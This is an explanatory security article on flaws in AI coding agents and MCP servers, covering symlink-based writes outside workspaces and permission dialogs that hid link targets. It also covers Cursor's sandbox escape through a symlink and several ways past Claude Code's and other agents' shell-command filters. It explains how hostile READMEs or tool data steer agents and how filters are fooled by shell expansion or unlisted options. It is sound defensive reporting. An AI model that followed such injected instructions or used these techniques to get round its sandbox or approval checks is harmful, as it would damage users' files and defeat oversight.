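Git's staging command refuses files from outside the repository. The server instead called a function in GitPython, a Python library for working with repositories, that did not make the same check on relative paths. The function copied the outside file's contents into the repository's records, where a diff could then show them to the model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) warns that a later commit and push could also send them to another machine.

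The maintainers had nearly fixed this by accident five months earlier, while dealing with an unrelated bug. In summer 2025, when a model asked the server to stage everything, GitPython's function also staged Git's internal files and could corrupt the repository. In *fix*, the contributor tajbaba999 (2025) switched that case to Git's own command but still used GitPython to stage individual files. A maintainer, domdomegg, asked twice why the server shouldn't use Git's command for everything.

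domdomegg consulted Claude, which answered that the library function was more efficient for individual files, but that using Git's command throughout would work correctly and remove the special case. domdomegg slightly preferred that option and wrote, "I don't think performance is what we're optimising for here." But the proposal was an improvement as it stood, and domdomegg merged it on 11 August. Everyone in the exchange was concerned with reliability and tidiness, and nobody mentioned files outside the repository. The half of the function that still used the library became the 2026 vulnerability.

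On 4 January 2026 a maintainer, olaservo (2026), proposed to fix the flaw with a hand-written path check and 14 new tests. The contributor 0dd, who had also removed `git_init`, argued for using Git's own command instead, and olaservo closed the proposal the same day. Git's command was the better choice because it applies its own rule to the paths it is about to use. Switching to it does bring back the risk of argument injection, since file names can also begin with a dash, so developers who switch should put an end-of-options marker before the names.

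Version 2026.1.14 contains this fix, and the CVE record appeared six weeks later, on 25 February. MITRE's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that listed no known exploitation as of 26 February.

The current server also guards against Git's own form of redirection. A repository can contain a small text file or a setting that directs Git to records or working files stored elsewhere. Developers use this to work on two branches side by side. The kernel doesn't follow these pointers, so a canonical path doesn't reveal them. A repository nested inside Ana's recipes could therefore pass a path check while Git worked on files elsewhere. According to the current README, the server now also checks the directories Git would use and refuses a nested repository that points outside.

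## Six coding assistants that wrote through symbolic links

Beber's attack on Anthropic's file server worked only if somebody had first put a symbolic link on the user's computer. Users of coding assistants often do this themselves without noticing. They can get a link by downloading a stranger's project, because Git stores symbolic links along with ordinary files and recreates them when somebody downloads a repository. In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz began testing coding assistants with such a project. All six of the well-known products they tried wrote to files outside the workspace.

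### One project, six products

The test in Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July 2026, needed only a small repository. One of its files looked like project settings but was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home directory. The README contained instructions to add text to those settings. When the user asked the assistant to set up the project, the model read the README and called its file-writing tool with the link's path. The kernel then followed the link to the file in the home directory.

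For Ana, the link might be a file called `menu.json` in a stranger's recipe project that points to one of her letters. When she asks her assistant to set up the project, it writes a line about soup into the letter. Wiz targeted more important files, including the shell's startup file and the list of keys that allow remote login to the computer. A stranger who can add a line to either file may be able to run commands on that computer.

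The products differed mainly in what they showed the user, and when.

| Product | What the user saw | CVE | Fixed version | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | an "Undo" button, after the write | CVE-2026-12958 | language server 1.69.0 | fixed |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | a question that named the link, before the write | none | disputed | report rejected |
| Augment | no question and no undo button | none | none announced | acknowledged |
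| Cursor | a question that named the link, before the write | CVE-2026-50549 | 3.0 | fixed |
| Antigravity (Google) | a question that named the link, before the write | pending | update of 22 May 2026 | fixed |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | "Accept" and "Reject" buttons, after the write | none | none announced | acknowledged |

Wiz lists Augment and Windsurf as "in progress", but writes in the same post that both companies went silent. Augment acknowledged the reports in February and promised an update. Cognition took from 2 March to 23 June to confirm that it had received Wiz's report. Neither company seems to have announced a fix since, though a quiet fix in an automatic update would be easy to miss.

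Wiz says the other three vendors released fixes promptly. By its own timeline, Google took 85 days and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, took 83, only slightly less time than Anthropic had taken to fix its file server.

All six assistants wrote through the link, but Wiz chose the products, and it doesn't report how many times it ran each test or whether a model ever declined to follow the README. The study is therefore better evidence about the tool layers, which let the write through, than about how often a model would request such a write. SecurityWeek points out that Google owns Wiz, but Wiz still rated the flaw in Google's Antigravity as critical. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaws in real attacks.

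In May 2026 the security company Adversa AI had described attacks of this kind under the name SymJack. In these attacks, a developer approves one path and the kernel writes to another.

### The link, the question and the timing

Wiz's results mix three programming mistakes, and a developer who repairs one of them can easily leave the others in place.

All six products followed the link and allowed a write outside the workspace. As with the file server, the fix is to find the canonical path and then check whether it is inside the workspace. Course slides from UT Austin give the rule as "Resolve the object before checking the boundary". The sample function on the slides also rejects anything that isn't already a file. That suits a tool that only reads files, but a coding assistant also has to create them, and new files cause much of the trouble.

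Amazon Q Developer, a family of plugins for code editors, had a flaw of this kind. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) traces the missing check to Language Servers for AWS, a component that all the plugins contain, so one repair covered the plugins for four editors. The component normally updates itself, but people whose networks block updates have to install version 1.69.0 or later. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.5, which is high.

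An assistant could refuse every link that leads out of the workspace, but some people create such links on purpose, for example to share one settings file among several projects. It can instead ask the user about them, but the user can only decide well if the question includes the necessary information.

The permission prompts in Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity showed the link's name but not its target. MITRE's catalogue lists this weakness as CWE-451, which covers user interfaces that misrepresent critical information. If Ana's assistant asks whether it may edit `menu.json`, she has no reason to refuse, because the screen doesn't show that the edit will change a letter.

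Wiz found the clearest case in Claude Code, where the model's reasoning described the file as "a symbolic link to the Claude settings file", but the dialog asked only about `project_settings.json`. Wiz also quotes the same remark about a zsh configuration file twice, first as Claude Code's reasoning and later as a chat message from Augment, so one of those attributions may be a mistake. Noticing the link offers little protection if the code that draws the dialog doesn't use the model's reasoning. That code can get the canonical path itself with a single library call. Wiz recommends resolving links before showing any dialog and adding an explicit warning when the real path is outside the workspace.

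Showing the right path creates a further problem that Wiz does not discuss. Another program can redirect the link during the seconds or minutes a user takes to answer the dialog, which is the time-of-check to time-of-use gap again. If the tool shows the canonical path but then writes through the original name, the user may approve a change to one file while the tool changes another. The tool should at least write to the path it displayed. It would do better to follow Bishop and Dilger by opening the file before asking and making the change through the file descriptor.

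Windsurf and Amazon Q had a different problem. They wrote to the disk before the user had accepted or rejected the change, and undoing a change doesn't always undo its effects. Suppose Ana has a shopping list that a delivery program reads every minute. If an assistant adds twelve kilos of flour and she clicks "Reject" two minutes later, the list is correct again, but the program has already ordered the flour.

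Windsurf's dialog appeared after the file had already been changed, and its "Accept" and "Reject" buttons wrongly suggested that nothing had happened yet. Amazon's "Undo" button was at least accurate. The fix is to keep the proposed change in memory, or in a temporary copy, until the user answers. AWS's bulletin mentions only the missing link check, and it is unclear whether Amazon Q now waits before it writes to ordinary files in the workspace. If it doesn't, the risk is smaller, since a developer can usually restore those files with Git.

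### Cursor's fallback to the unresolved path

Cursor, an AI code editor, did check where links led. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, its agent found the canonical path before each write and checked that it was inside the workspace. When it could not find the canonical path, it used the original path and wrote without asking for approval.

Write p for the requested path, c(p) for its canonical path and W for the workspace. Cursor tested whether q was inside W, where

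q = c(p) if resolution succeeded, and
q = p if resolution failed.

A link in the workspace always has a path p inside W, so whenever resolution failed, the test passed no matter where the link led.

| Requested path | Can Cursor resolve it? | Path compared with the workspace | Write without approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ordinary file in the workspace | yes | the file's real path | yes |
| a link to an existing file outside | yes | the target's real path | no |
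| a link to an outside file that doesn't exist yet | no | the link's own path | yes |
| a link to an outside file on a path without read permission | no | the link's own path | yes |

Unix grants read and write permissions separately, so a program may be able to write to a path it can't read, as in the last row.

Cursor's developers presumably added the fallback so that the agent could create new files, as Anthropic's developers did in the file server. Unlike Anthropic's fallback, Cursor's ran only after a real failure.

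Limiting the fallback to "does not exist" errors, the narrow fix for the file server, isn't enough here because a link to a missing file produces the same error as an ordinary new file. Writing to that link still creates a file outside the workspace. The program has to either check whether the entry itself is a link and where it leads, or request that the kernel create the file only if nothing has that name yet. That request fails if the name belongs to a link, even one whose target is missing. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.0, but the advisory doesn't describe the new code.

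The official score is 9.3, which is critical, because the bug in Cursor's file tool also let an agent disable the sandbox for terminal commands. Cursor ran these commands in a sandbox by default, using a small helper program stored outside the workspace. An agent that could write anywhere could overwrite the helper, and later commands would then run without the sandbox.

Itay Ravia, who heads a research group at the network security company Cato Networks, had reported this flaw eight days before Wiz, on 19 February. Ravia (2026) explains in *DuneSlide* that Cursor's agent could create the link itself after reading malicious text in a web search result or in data from an MCP server, so an attacker didn't need the user to download a repository. He points out that in most older software, an outsider has no way to create links on somebody else's machine.

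Cursor rejected Ravia's report after four days, saying that misuse of MCP servers was outside its threat model (the description of attacks that a product should withstand). Ravia then wrote to Cursor's security team, which reopened the case.

The accounts disagree on when users got the fix. Wiz dates it to 5 June. According to Ravia, Cursor confirmed on 1 June that version 3.0, released on 2 April, already contained the fix. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026) gives 25 June as the publication date of the CVE record and doesn't name a finder. If Ravia is right, the fix was available for twelve weeks before the CVE record described the flaw.

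Wiz's test also doesn't quite match the CVE it is listed under. The CVE describes a write that nobody approved, but in the test the user clicked "Accept" after Cursor showed the proposed change under the link's name. The CVE record doesn't mention the approval dialog, so it is unclear from the record whether version 3.0 now shows users the target of a link.

### Claude Code's repeated link repairs

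Anthropic began fixing link-following bugs in Claude Code before Wiz's study. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it published three advisories about links.

The earliest bug concerned deny rules, which list files that Claude Code must not open. Suppose Ana denies access to her letters, but her project contains a symbolic link called `menu` that leads to one. A request for `menu` doesn't match the text of her rule, so Claude Code could open the letter. MITRE's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025) reports that versions before 1.0.120 failed to account for symbolic links when checking deny rules.

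A few months later, Claude Code's deny rules failed on a link again. *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface*, by the security company Terra Security, reports that Claude Code would read a restricted file through a link. The company's researcher had noticed that many new security testing tools were wrappers around Claude Code, and wondered what would happen if someone ran one on a malicious repository. Anthropic fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-25724, in version 2.1.7.

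Both flaws were in the same component, and their descriptions are almost the same. NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) attributes the later one to a failure to "strictly enforce" deny rules for files reached through links. The 2025 fix may have missed one way of opening a file, or a later change may have undone it. Outsiders can't easily find out which. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59829* reports that a search for the first fix's code failed because the public repository had no 1.x versions.

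The later flaw has a low score of 2.3. Terra concedes that the flaw may not look severe on its own, but argues that comments in a repository could lead the model to inspect the linked file. The score also doesn't reflect that people write deny rules for the files that matter most to them.

An unofficial guide, brewpirate's *Rule grammar*, sets out how the rules treat links now. Write p for the link's path and t for its target. Let D be true for a path that matches a deny rule and A for one that matches an allow rule. Then

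access is denied if D(p) ∨ D(t), and
access is allowed without a question only if A(p) ∧ A(t),

where ∧ means "and". One match is enough to deny, but both paths have to match before a file opens without a question. With these rules, Ana's letter is safe under either name. A link from an allowed directory to an unlisted file leads to a question.

The third advisory, CVE-2026-39861, involved different parts of the program. According to a University of Vermont support page, Claude Code has two kinds of limits, permission rules and a sandbox. The Claude Code process checks the permission rules before a tool runs. The operating system's kernel enforces the sandbox, which covers shell commands and any programs they start, but not Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files.

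According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it. The sandbox allowed this because creating a link changes only the directory that contains it. If Claude Code's own process, which ran outside the sandbox, later wrote to a path that went through the link, it wrote outside the workspace without asking the user.

Neither part could have done this alone. Cyata had found the same kind of combination in Anthropic's file server and Git server, but here both parts were in one product. The earlier fixes could not have prevented it, because they made Claude Code enforce a list of forbidden files. A file outside the workspace might not be on such a list, and Claude Code did not request permission to leave the workspace.

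Anthropic fixed this flaw in version 2.1.64. The advisory doesn't specify whether the new version stops sandboxed commands from creating such links or resolves links before the unsandboxed process writes. Resolving links would cover more cases, because links also arrive with downloaded repositories. The changelog on Anthropic's website has no entry for version 2.1.64. It skips from version 2.1.63, of 28 February 2026, to version 2.1.66, of 4 March. The CVE record followed on 21 April.

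More link bugs turned up after version 2.1.68. The next changelog entry includes a fix for another bug with new files, which could end up outside the working directory when created through a linked parent directory. This happened in a mode that accepts edits automatically, so no confirmation dialog would have appeared.

On Windows, Claude Code could also delete files through links. It sometimes works in a separate copy of a project, and if that copy contained a link to another directory, removing the copy could delete files outside it. *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.205* lists the fix. By then Anthropic had fixed link handling for reading, writing, creating and deleting files in separate releases. Eve found a similar gap between operations in iceener's file server. A developer can avoid this gap by using one function to resolve paths for every operation, though that function must also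 handle files that don't exist yet.

### What the user had agreed to

Wiz reported the Claude Code result to Anthropic on 14 February 2026. Anthropic closed the report a day later as "informative", the same status that Cyata's first report on the Git server had received.

Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a directory before it starts a session there. Anthropic replied that Wiz's scenario, a malicious link in a trusted directory, was outside the product's threat model because the user had confirmed that trust and then approved the edit.

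This position is coherent, because a hostile project can do harm in many ways once a user has decided to trust it. For example, it may contain build scripts, which the user will eventually run with or without an assistant. If developers treated every consequence of trusting a bad project as a flaw in their product, the list of flaws would have no clear limit, and asking users whether they trust a project would serve no purpose.

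Wiz answered that consent needs accurate information. A user who sees the name of a settings file can't sensibly decide whether to allow a write to the list of login keys. Wiz calls such consent "formally present but substantively empty". It also describes the matter as a question of design philosophy and doesn't claim to have the final answer.

Wiz has the better argument about the dialog itself. The user had agreed to trust a directory, but the file that changed was outside it. Claude Code also asks for approval of individual edits in trusted directories, which would be pointless if trusting the directory were enough. Users can't properly review an edit if the prompt leaves out the real file.

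Wiz's appeal to the other vendors is weaker. Wiz says "the majority of vendors" treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and fixed it, but it names only Google, AWS and Cursor, which are half of the six.

AWS's bulletin also covers a better precedent, CVE-2026-12957. That flaw let Amazon Q automatically run commands from a project's configuration files, but only after the user had agreed to trust the workspace. AWS still treated it as a vulnerability and fixed it.

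Anthropic's advisories suggest which attacks it counts as vulnerabilities. It accepted CVE-2026-39861 as one, although exploiting it also depended on malicious text that Claude Code read during a session. The obvious difference is that Claude Code wrote outside the workspace without asking in that case, whereas in Wiz's test it asked and the user agreed. If Anthropic holds users responsible for the edits they approve, the wording of the approval question matters a great deal.

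The two companies also give different accounts of what Claude Code displayed at the time. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and shows a dialog that named only the link. It adds that versions from 2.1.173 on resolve links and warn users before writing to sensitive files. When Wiz asked whether its report had prompted this change, Anthropic declined to comment.

On 7 July, the day before publication, Anthropic sent Wiz a correction. The warning in the edit dialog had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, after an internal review. The refusal to comment had been an automatic reply. Wiz added this statement to its post but left 2.1.42, a later version than 2.1.32, in its table. Neither company has explained how both accounts can be correct. (ITPro places the warning around the time when Wiz revealed its findings, which conflicts with Anthropic's date.)

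The changelog doesn't settle the question, but it does show Anthropic improving the information in its dialogs. Since version 2.1.49, released on 19 February, questions about restricted paths have included the reason for the restriction. A later release corrected the dialog for commands that change to an outside directory and then run something else. The old dialog offered only to allow reading from that directory, while the new one also shows the command that would run there. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic went further on the screen that lists recently blocked actions. Users can no longer approve an action there unless they can read all of it, even if the terminal window is just too short to show it.

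The same update lets users avoid some of these questions with the setting `permissions.blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which makes Claude Code's file tools refuse any path outside the working directories in every permission mode. The changelog entry doesn't mention links. The setting would protect Ana's letter only if Claude Code resolves `menu.json` before checking whether the file is inside the working directories.

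## Command filters that misread the shell

Coding agents also have a tool that runs shell commands, and a single command can do anything that a file tool blocks. Most agents ask the user before running a command, unless a filter in the tool layer classifies it as harmless. Google released one such agent, Gemini CLI, on 25 June 2025. Two days later, the security company Tracebit reported that the agent's filter checked only the first command on a line.

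### Gemini CLI and the second command

Gemini CLI asked before running a command, and the user could approve that command for the rest of the session. Suppose Ana asks it to explain a stranger's recipe project. It asks to run `grep`, a standard text-search program, on the README, and she approves `grep` for the session because she expects more searches.

A shell accepts several commands on one line, but Gemini CLI checked only the first against the user's list of approved commands. A line that searched the README and then printed a calendar would have passed as a search. Gemini CLI displayed the commands it ran, but Tracebit found a way to hide the end of a long one.

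Google rated the report's severity S4 on the day it arrived and raised it to S1 on 23 July. It released a fix in version 0.1.14 on 25 July, 28 days after the report, and Tracebit published three days later. The fixed version shows the user the whole command line and asks about each additional program in it. The flaw can't have been hard to spot, because several other people found it independently in the month before the fix.

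Google replied that Gemini CLI's security model centres on sandboxing, and that anyone who runs it without a sandbox sees a permanent red warning. But Tracebit points out that running without a sandbox is the default. People who kept the default had only the filter and their own attention to protect them.

Tracebit also examined OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude and found neither vulnerable, crediting both with "robust parsing of commands". Researchers later got past both tools' command checks with other attacks. Pillar Security found that Codex's command-line version ran a Git command without asking the user for approval, and that this command could overwrite a repository's configuration. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0.

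### Why agents don't ask every time

Agents run many commands. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* explains that existing programs are faster and better tested than search and version-control functions developers could write themselves, and that using them saves work. So an agent searching a project for a word runs `grep`, often dozens of times in one task.

Asking users to approve every command would be tiresome and might not protect anyone. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. Anthropic also had a research vendor pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from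 about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in a prepared environment where none of their own files were at risk, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also used the results to argue for fewer prompts. Still, the drop during a session is hard to explain except by habit, and it gives developers a security reason, as well as a commercial one, to ask less often.

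By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

To ask for approval less often without trusting every command, the tool layer has to tell harmless commands from dangerous ones. Most developers chose to do this by checking the command's text.

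### Two interpreters after the check

A command goes through two steps of interpretation before it takes effect. First the shell removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and splits the result into words. Then the program named by the first word interprets the remaining words.

Write s for the text and v for the shell's surroundings, such as its variables and the files in the current directory. For a single command,

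S(s, v) = (a₀, a₁, …, aₙ), and
effect = P(a₁, …, aₙ), where P is the program called a₀.

A filter that reads only s has to predict both S and P, so it must imitate the shell and the option parser of every program on its list. It also has to predict v, which may change before the command runs.

The shell replaces an unquoted asterisk with the names of the files in a directory, so a program can receive an option that the user never typed. If Ana's recipes directory contains a file called `-r` and she lists everything with an asterisk, the listing program treats `-r` as an option and reverses its order. Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Code gives this as the reason the program prompts the user about unquoted asterisks in commands such as `find` and `sort`, which have options that can write files or run programs.

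### Eight ways past Claude Code's filter

Early versions of Claude Code had a list of more than 70 patterns for commands that they would run without asking. Each pattern was a regular expression, a formula that describes a set of strings. Beber, who had found the path flaws in Anthropic's file server, got past the pattern for `echo`, a command that prints its text. According to Cymulate, the quoted text could close the quotation early and start a second command. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) rates this flaw, CVE-2025-54795, as high severity (8.7) and lists version 1.0.20 as the fix.

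The choice of commands was also a problem, because Beber's copy of the list included several programs that contact other machines. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an advisory from two weeks later, reports that the list of safe commands was so broad that Claude Code could read a file and send its contents over the network without asking the user.

Then RyotaK, a security engineer at the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, noticed Claude Code running a command that he had not approved. He investigated and found eight ways to make it run any command. RyotaK (2026) explains in *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* that the filter combined an allowlist of program names with a blocklist of options and characters for many of those programs. The eight flaws share one identifier, CVE-2025-66032, but have five different causes.

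| Cause | Flaws | What the filter assumed | Would a list of permitted options help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dangerous option missing from the blocklist | 3 | all other options are harmless | yes |
| an abbreviated option | 1 | an option has only one spelling | yes |
| disagreement over which word is a value | 1 | every option is followed by a value | yes, if it records which options take values |
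| a feature inside the program that runs commands | 1 | text that isn't an option is only data | no |
| expansion by the shell after the check | 2 | the text is already in its final form | no |

The missing options belonged to `man`, `sort` and `history`, which show manual pages, sort lines and list earlier commands. Anthropic's developers had blocked the `man` options that choose a program to display its pages, but missed another that chooses a program for HTML pages. For `sort`, they had blocked the option that writes to a file but not one that names a helper program for compression. They had also overlooked that `history` can write to files. Such omissions are hard to avoid when developers have to think of every dangerous option in dozens of programs.

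A blocklist can name every dangerous option and still miss abbreviations. Git accepts a shortened form of a long option if the first letters are enough to identify it. The filter looked only for a dangerous option's full name, so it missed the shortened form, which Git then treated as the full option.

The third cause involved `xargs`, a program that runs another program on a list of items. The filter permitted `xargs` only with six harmless programs, such as one that counts words. To find the program's name, the filter skipped the options before it, and it treated every option as one that could have a value after it. When an option took no value, the filter skipped the next word as if it were one, and `xargs` ran that word as a program.

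`sed` edits text according to instructions written in its own small language, and one of those instructions runs a shell command. The filter checked the options but not the instructions.

The last two flaws depended on how the shell expands variables. One filter pattern allowed a search program to take any search text without spaces. A reference to a variable whose value is a space contains no space itself, so it passed the filter. The shell then replaced it with the space, splitting one word into several, one of which could be an option. (RyotaK groups this flaw with the `xargs` one, as a difference of interpretation, but here the shell changed the words after the check.) The other, more general flaw was that Bash, the most common shell on Linux, can expand a variable's value a second time, so an attacker could build a command from pieces that each looked acceptable.

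The official record makes this case look smaller than it was. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025), published on 3 December, mentions errors with the variable that separates words and with short options, a description that fits only two or three of the eight flaws. Its severity score of 8.8 is high, which is appropriate for a flaw that lets a stranger's README run programs.

### A list of permitted options

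In version 1.0.93, Anthropic fixed the eight flaws. According to RyotaK, the company replaced the blocklist with an allowlist, and he recommends that other developers do the same.

In October 2025, Adam Chester, a security engineer at SpecterOps, came across the new check while looking for a way to make Claude Code run a command. *An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025) shows part of the check's table, which lists the permitted options for each program and the kind of value each option takes. The table had twenty entries for `sed`. If the developers forgot to list an option, Claude Code now asked the user for approval. The table also recorded which options take no value, which the old filter had got wrong for `xargs`.

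But one of the permitted `sed` options introduces editing instructions, and for these the developers had gone back to a blocklist. A separate function checked them against five patterns for dangerous instructions, but it missed some ways of writing the instructions that read and write files. Chester could therefore make Claude Code write to any file the user could, including the shell's startup file, and so run commands.

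The `sed` check felt "like an afterthought" to Chester compared with the effort elsewhere. He reported the flaw, CVE-2025-64755, on 24 October, and Anthropic fixed it a week later, on 31 October, in version 2.0.31. The fixes for the file server and the Git server took months.

Any allowlist that describes text can fail in the same way. Snowflake, a data company, released a coding agent called Cortex Code that treated `cat`, a command that prints files, as safe. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* reports a flaw in the agent's command check two days after the release. A shell can run one command to supply the input of another, and the agent didn't look for that inside a `cat` command. Snowflake has since fixed the flaw. Simon Willison, a programmer who had seen such lists in many agents, calls them "inherently unreliable" in his own *Snowflake Cortex AI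 Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* (2026).

RyotaK and Willison are both partly right. An allowlist blocks anything the developer forgot to list, which would have prevented five of the eight flaws in Claude Code. It can't help when the filter and the shell parse the same text differently, or when a permitted argument is itself a small program.

In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed three more flaws in how Claude Code checked commands. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) describes a parsing error that let commands run through `find` without approval. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25723* (2026) describes another flaw involving `sed`, which arose when `sed` received text from `echo` and the user had turned on automatic acceptance of edits. The third, in OSV's *GHSA-66q4-vfjg-2qhh* (2026), arose when a command changed directory before writing to a file, so that a protected folder no longer appeared under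 the name the check looked for.

Claude Code now asks the user whenever it can't fully parse a command, and always asks about commands longer than 10,000 characters. It also asks when a command sets certain special shell variables, including the one that controls how the shell splits words, and when a change of directory is followed by a Git command, because a repository can make Git run programs. This follows the principle of failing closed, which the file server's `catch` block violated.

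Users can still write their own rules for commands, but Anthropic's documentation calls patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". For example, a rule meant to let a download program contact only one website stops matching if the address comes from a variable. A rule that forbids a program covers the way Claude usually writes the command, but "isn't a security boundary around the program". Course slides from UT Austin sensibly describe such rules as guardrails against accidents.

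### Tools that avoid the shell

A developer can avoid the shell by starting each program directly, which is the standard remedy for command injection. In the notation above, this removes S and leaves only P.

In October 2025 the security company Trail of Bits described attacks on three popular agents, which it didn't name because the vendors were still dealing with the reports. Most of the agents it has examined run commands without a shell, but many of them never check the commands' options, which leaves them open to argument injection.

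The first agent let the model run a project's unit tests without asking. The Go programming language's test command has an option that names another program to run the tests with, so the model could also run any program without asking.

The second had more safeguards. Its developers had filtered the well-known options that run programs, and it asked before creating files. But they had not restricted the options of a Git command and a text-search command. Trail of Bits used the Git command to create a file and the search command to run it. Cyata found a similar combination in Anthropic's file server and Git server.

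The third agent had no general command tool. It gave the model narrow tools, such as one for finding files, and each tool built its own command from the model's arguments. The search program could interpret search text as a command-line option, as happened with revision names in Anthropic's Git server.

A narrow tool is much easier to repair than a general one, because the developer knows where the model's text goes and can put an end-of-options marker before it. The developer can't do this when the model writes the whole command, because the model is supposed to choose the options too. For this reason, Trail of Bits prefers narrow tools to lists of safe commands, although it ranks a sandbox above both.

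The three examples show that the flaw can remain in agents whose developers had already taken precautions. They don't show how common it is, because the company picked them. The article also doesn't name the products, so readers can't check whether their own agent is among them or has a fix.

### Adversa's survey of eleven agents

Researchers at the security company Adversa AI found a way around the command filter of Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, and then examined ten other popular open-source agents. *GuardFall*, which the company published on 30 June 2026, concludes that ten of the eleven agents left the shell open to attack.

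The researchers took the filter out of the code of each agent that had one and ran it on test commands that used five old techniques. Three relied on changes the shell makes to text after the check: it removes quotation marks, turns variables into spaces and inserts the output of one command into another. The fourth hid a command in encoded text, which a later part of the line decoded and ran. The fifth used ordinary programs with options that make them destructive. Where the researchers found a gap, they also ran the whole agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and checked whether a marker file had changed.

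| Protection between the model and the shell | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| patterns applied to the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | Hermes failed on all five techniques; 16 of 16 test commands passed in opencode and 22 of 23 in Goose |
| patterns applied after splitting the text into words | Cline (optional filter), Roo-Code | 2 of 13 and 4 of 18 passed |
| the user's approval only | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | no filter to test; exposed when approval is automatic |
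| a container, meaning a disposable, isolated environment | OpenHands, SWE-agent | protected until the user switches to local mode |
| an evaluator with several stages | Continue | 0 of 21 ran without a question |

The "ten of eleven" figure combines very different situations. Only the five agents in the first two rows had a text filter that someone could fool. The next three relied on the user, and the two with containers were safe by default. Only the first five provide evidence about whether text matching works, but that evidence is strong. Splitting the text into words first, as the shell does, made a large difference.

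The researchers tested Cline's filter on 13 dangerous commands, and 8 passed when it used only a blocklist, compared with 2 when it also used an allowlist.

The first of Adversa's two preconditions for a successful attack is that the model complies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the researchers told it directly to run a destructive command, but ran the same command when it appeared as a step in a project's build instructions. The researchers tested only this model, and others might be easier or harder to trick.

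The second precondition is that no person approves the command. This happens when the agent is set to run commands automatically or the user has switched a container to local mode. Adversa says this is normal in automated testing systems, where nobody is present to approve commands, but gives no figures. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start without permission prompts, which makes the claim more believable, though Adversa didn't test Claude Code.

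Its main example, an attack on Plandex, is an odd choice for a report about filters. A contributor hid a destructive step in a project's build file, and the agent triggered it by running the project's tests in the usual way. Even a filter that parsed the command exactly as the shell does would have missed the attack, because the harmful step was in a file that the command used.

### Continue's five stages

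Continue, a coding assistant for editors, did best. Its evaluator uses five stages to decide whether to run each command, ask the user, or refuse.

1. It splits the text into words by the shell's own rules, which removes stray quotation marks.
2. It looks for variables. If it finds one, it asks, whatever the program is.
3. It looks for commands inside the command and judges each of them in the same way.
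4. It checks whether the line passes data to a shell or another interpreter, and asks if so.
5. It compares the result with a list of destructive commands, which it refuses even if the user has allowed them.

The third stage has a simple rule. If the verdicts are in the order run < ask < refuse, then

V(outer command) ≥ V(inner command),

so a harmless command can't carry a more dangerous one past the check. The second and fourth stages don't try to work out what the shell will do. They recognise the situations in which the evaluator can't know, and hand the decision to the user.

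Continue let none of the 21 commands that had fooled other filters run without asking first, and in live tests of its default mode, it asked about or refused all 24 test commands. SecurityWeek's *Decades-Old Bash Tricks Expose AI Coding Agents to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that this one agent blocked all the tricks. Adversa itself is more cautious and lists two remaining gaps, for commands nested inside a quoted argument and for the many programs with destructive options that aren't on Continue's list.

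Results were much worse in automatic mode, a setting in Continue's command-line version that turns every "ask" into "run". With it on, 18 of the 24 commands ran or would have run. The list of refusals still applied and blocked the other six.

Those numbers also make the perfect score in default mode less reassuring. For 18 of the 24 commands, the only safeguard was a question to the user, which Adversa counts as a success. If users behaved like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused about one dangerous command in seven, most of those 18 would have run.

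The evaluator also prompts the user about many harmless commands. According to Adversa AI, Continue prompts for commands such as one that creates a folder named after the current month, using a nested date command to get the month. It also prompts for any mention of the home directory through a variable. Adversa expects several such prompts in a session and concedes that they are why people switch to automatic mode. It suggests that the command-line version should keep asking, as the editor version does. Somebody still has to decide what an unattended session does when nobody answers.

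### Repairs since the survey

Hermes now refuses dangerous commands by default in scheduled and other unattended sessions, according to Nous Research's *Security* documentation as of late November 2026. It also refuses them if a user is present but doesn't respond within five minutes.

Nous Research seems to have been slow to act. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9367* (2026), which describes a flaw in Hermes's check for dangerous commands, dates from 24 May, five weeks before Adversa's report, and notes that the vendor had not responded. The documented version of Hermes now removes simple disguises from a command before matching it against patterns, and refuses commands whose quotation marks it can't parse. It also blocks a short list of catastrophic commands, such as wiping the whole disk, even with approvals switched off. It is unclear how many of the other nine agents have changed their checks.

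Hermes also passes suspicious commands to a second language model by default. The model approves commands it classifies as low-risk, rejects those it classifies as dangerous and leaves doubtful cases to the user. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code similarly uses a classifier to review actions in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026.

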